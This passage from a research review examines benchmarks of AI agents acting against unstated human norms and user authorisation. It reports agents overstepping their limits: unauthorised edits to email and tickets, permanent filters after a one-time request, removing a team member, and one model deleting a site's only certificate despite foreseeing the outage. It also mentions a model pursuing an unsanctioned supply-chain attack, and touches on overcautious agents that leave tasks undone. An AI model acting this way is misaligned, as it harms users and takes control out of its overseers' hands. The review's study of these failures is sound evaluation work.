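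Li and colleagues instead asked 12 newer models to suggest their own action, and measured how closely it matched one of several that annotators had listed as reasonable. The models' average scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match. Three people who tried the task on 30 of the videos averaged 0.26. The comparison is not exact, but it suggests that a low score doesn't necessarily mean bad judgement, since there are usually many reasonable things to do next. Counting unacceptable suggestions would better measure how often models propose something people would object to.

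Models do much better when they only have to judge whether somebody has broken a norm. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o, by then an old model, judged 98.75% of written cases and 92.5% of pictures correctly. The test covered just five norms, and the models did worse on norms about how to treat people who break other norms. *NormViz* (2026) is stricter. It uses pairs of images that show contrasting behaviour, based on norms from 16 countries, and the model has to judge each image separately. A model that reacts only to the setting will get at most one image in each pair right.

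A model can also confuse what people are doing with what it should do. In a trial on 543 EgoNormia questions, *EgoGapBench* (2026) added an answer option that described an action visible in the video. Models became much more likely to choose that option, and their accuracy fell. Adding an unrelated option did not have this effect. The result is a reason for caution about expecting machines to learn good conduct by watching. It is also consistent with *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026), which concludes that models identify visible objects more reliably than they interpret actions or intentions.

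### Foreseeing the effects of one's own action

To avoid breaking a vase, a robot must recognise that a broken vase is bad and also foresee that it is about to break one. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested this foresight with short stories about time travel. In one story, a dance can take place only if a golden dragon's head left the hall on the performers' van. The agent may travel back and put the head on the van, but it can't change anything it has already seen in a record. If it first looks at a photo taken after the van left and sees the head still in the hall, it can no longer put the head on the van. Looking at the photo first cuts the agent's chance of success from 100% to 30%.

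In 30 stories with a trap like this, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the harmful record in 56% of attempts, GPT-6 Luna in 39%, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28% and DeepSeek Flash in 4%. The agents spoiled only their own chances, so disregard for other people cannot explain these results. They also understood the rule. After reading the record, Haiku and Luna almost always gave up the change they could no longer make, while Sonnet sometimes tried it but nearly always said it would fail.

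A reminder prevented most of the harmful readings. Zhang added the same warning under every record, that reading the record could make some changes impossible. The warning did not identify the dangerous record, but harmful readings fell to 3% for Haiku, 6% for Luna and 1% for Sonnet. The models could work out what would happen, but did so reliably only when prompted at the moment of choice. They may do better with vases, which they have often read about, than with an invented rule about time. Still, a household robot could fail in the same way if it knows that wet glue doesn't hold but never thinks about glue while clearing a table.

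### Following a rule that nobody mentioned

In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing both whether models recognise objectionable states and whether they then avoid them. They built 550 simulated scenes in which an agent can achieve an ordinary goal either properly or improperly. For example, to reach a place across the road, it can use the crosswalk or walk straight through the traffic. The instruction mentions only the destination, but the crosswalk is visible.

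GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of attempts and followed the unstated norm in 24.7%. They followed the norm in 43.9% of attempts when the instruction included a broad reminder, such as a mention of traffic rules, and in 63.8% when it stated the exact rule. The change was largest for tasks in which the agent should stay out of a private room. The models stayed out 0.7% of the time without help and 71.3% of the time when the instruction stated the rule.

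Zhao and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro other kinds of help.

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| The broad category of the norm | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A description of the relevant objects, with no norm | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

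The description helped almost as much as the rule, although it did not state what was proper. Gemini therefore already knew most of these norms but had failed to notice what made them relevant. The effect is probably somewhat inflated, because a person wrote each description, and their choice of which objects to mention hints at what matters. These results also help interpret the errors on EgoNormia, where models seemed to see well but judge badly. EgoNormia's answer options direct attention to the relevant parts of the scene, whereas an agent in the middle of a task has to find them itself.

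Even when given the exact rule, the three models broke the norm in more than a third of attempts. They may have disregarded the rule in some of these attempts, but they may also have been unable to combine it with the task. As the help became more explicit, failures in which the agent gave up either the goal or the norm for the sake of the other rose from 6.8% to 21.9% of attempts.

Some of the norms are debatable too. Without help, the models never washed the dishes they had used or returned a shared object to its place. A person would probably find this rude, but the user hadn't asked for either, and an agent that adds its own tasks can cause other problems.

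### Doing more than the user asked

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026) measures how often agents make unauthorised changes in SABENCH, a set of 201 simulated office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task specifies which changes the user has authorised, and a program checks every change the agent makes against that list. Across 11 models, agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although all the models completed similar shares of the tasks.

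In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a customer's complaint. The agent can see an internal ticket about the same problem, and four of the 11 models also commented on it. Many people would welcome this, but others might not want an agent to write in a shared record without being asked.

Among the runs counted as meeting the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. The figure falls to 4.1% without the 45 tasks in which the request is ambiguous, for example because two emails fit the user's description, and the agent should ask which one the user means. These tasks have no goal to check, so they count as successful whatever the agent does, and including them makes capable agents look more intrusive than they were.

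On the unambiguous tasks, 8.4% of runs (about 145) included an unauthorised change. In roughly 85 of those runs, the agent also failed to do what the user had asked, for example by replying to the wrong email. Most of the runs with unauthorised changes therefore look more like mistakes than excessive helpfulness.

The ambiguous requests are more relevant to the gap between knowing and acting. Every model had instructions to ask when a request was unclear and received the full contents of the mailbox, calendar and tickets at the start, but agents went ahead without asking in 38.8% of these runs. Since the models already had this information, they either did not notice the ambiguity or noticed it and guessed.

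When the prompt more specifically told GPT-5.4 to stop and ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user had not named, its rate of unauthorised changes on 115 of the riskier tasks fell from 18.3% to 5.2%. But the share of clear requests that it completed also fell, from about 93% to 66%. In a real office somebody would answer its questions, so some of the unfinished requests would be completed, though with delay and interruption.

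People would not always object to an unauthorised change. Three people independently judged 106 possible changes from these tasks, and 28 of the changes had no clear majority. For the other 78, the majority agreed with the program in 72 cases. In the remaining six, the majority accepted a change that the program had counted as a violation.

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe et al., 2026) describes cases that are easier to judge, in which agents went too far in a simulated workplace. One user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a one-time mailbox cleanup, and it created more than 23 permanent filters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to lock down sensitive files, and it also withdrew public access to a blog draft that somebody had shared on purpose. GLM-5 removed a protected person from a team channel without checking whether they were on leave.

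### Damage after finding the evidence

Some of these errors might be excusable because nobody had explained the state of the office to the agents. CAVE-BENCH, introduced in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), provides that explanation. In each of its 365 tasks, the agent's work is correct and the workspace files record the reasons for it, but somebody wrongly blames the work for a problem. The agent cannot access the facts that would settle the matter, so it should leave the work alone and ask for them. The 14 models tested instead damaged correct work in 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.06% (MiniMax-M2.7) of runs.

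In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for an error and asks the agent to sort it out. GPT-5.6 Sol found that there was no replacement certificate and recognised that removing the current one would stop all secure connections to the site, but removed it anyway. Three other models with the same evidence kept the certificate and asked its provider to check.

To separate such cases from those in which an agent had overlooked the evidence, Mao and colleagues used another language model to judge whether the agent had cited the supporting evidence before it changed anything. The model's labels matched those of experts in 88.3% of the runs the experts checked. Claude Sonnet 5 cited the evidence in 93% of runs and still damaged the work in 8% of those. The much smaller Qwen 3.5 9B cited it in only 25%, and nearly all of its damage came after it accepted blame without making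 full use of the evidence. Claude Opus 5 did damage in about 20% of runs, and in more than half of these it had already cited the evidence against the change. Stronger models therefore failed less often, but a larger share of their failures came after they had identified the evidence against the change.

The agents were also responding to people's wishes, since a manager's complaint is evidence of what somebody wants, and usually more recent evidence than a note in the files. They had to weigh an inferred preference for the existing arrangement against a current request, as Alice's robot does when she asks it to change a room she has carefully arranged. But the manager asked for the problem to be solved without saying how, and a person who complains about a certificate error doesn't want the site to go down.

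Mao and colleagues tested two simple measures to reduce the damage. Without them, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 together damaged the work in 41.9% of runs. The rate fell to 13.2% when the agent was told to find new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. It fell to 10.8% when a separate program blocked irreversible actions if the agent seemed to be accepting blame or overlooking evidence. Like the overseers in Calibrated Collective Oversight, that program does not rely on the agent to restrain itself.

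Unauthorised actions can also be more serious than damaging a file. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an investigation into why the model Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people rely on.

### Ignorance, failure to look and disregard

Missing knowledge is probably no longer the main problem for ordinary, widely shared objections. Gemini 3 Pro behaved almost as well when given a description of the scene as when given the rule, and a reminder that contained no new facts was enough to make Zhang's agents careful. Missing knowledge matters more when an objection is particular to one person. Pretraining teaches a model that people dislike broken vases, but it can't teach the model which of Alice's vases came from her grandmother. That requires evidence from her house, so RLSP and similar methods could still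 help.

A large share of the remaining errors occur because agents fail to look. GLM-5 could have checked whether the person it removed was on leave. In NormAct, the evidence was in view but the models did not attend to it, and Zhang's agents failed in the same way. Knowing more about human preferences would do little to fix either problem. Rewarding an agent for progress on its task would not help much either, because it gives the agent no reason to look for anything else.

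It is harder to show that a model disregarded an outcome it recognised as bad, but the certificate case is difficult to explain otherwise. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised the bad outcome, predicted that its action would cause it, and acted anyway. This need not involve anything like malice, since the model may have learned in training that making a visible change in response to a complaint usually earns approval. However, mentioning a harm in its output does not prove that the model took the harm into account when it chose.

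An experiment with the vase on Alice's table could tell these causes apart. Researchers would question the model in separate sessions, because a question during the task would serve as a reminder. They would show it the broken vase and ask whether Alice would mind, then describe lifting the vase by the wet handle and ask what would happen. Next, they would let the robot clear the table many times, adding one kind of help at a time. The table below gives invented results.

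| Help given, including all the help above it | Vases broken in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| A general reminder to think before moving each object | 28 |
| The contents of the note about the glue | 12 |
| A statement that Alice would be upset if the vase broke | 10 |

With these results, inattention would account for 12 of the 40 breakages, the unread note for 16, and ignorance of Alice's objection for two. The last ten could be due to disregard or clumsiness. To find out, the researchers would vary how long the careful lift takes. If the robot stops breaking vases when the careful lift takes no extra time, it had been breaking them to save time. If it still breaks them, it probably can't lift a vase safely.

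The researchers would also need a second table where the glue has dried and the handle is safe. A robot that refuses to touch either vase would never break one, but would leave both tables uncleared. The objections should come from the people who own the objects, because the judges of the office tasks could not agree on more than a quarter of the changes they saw.
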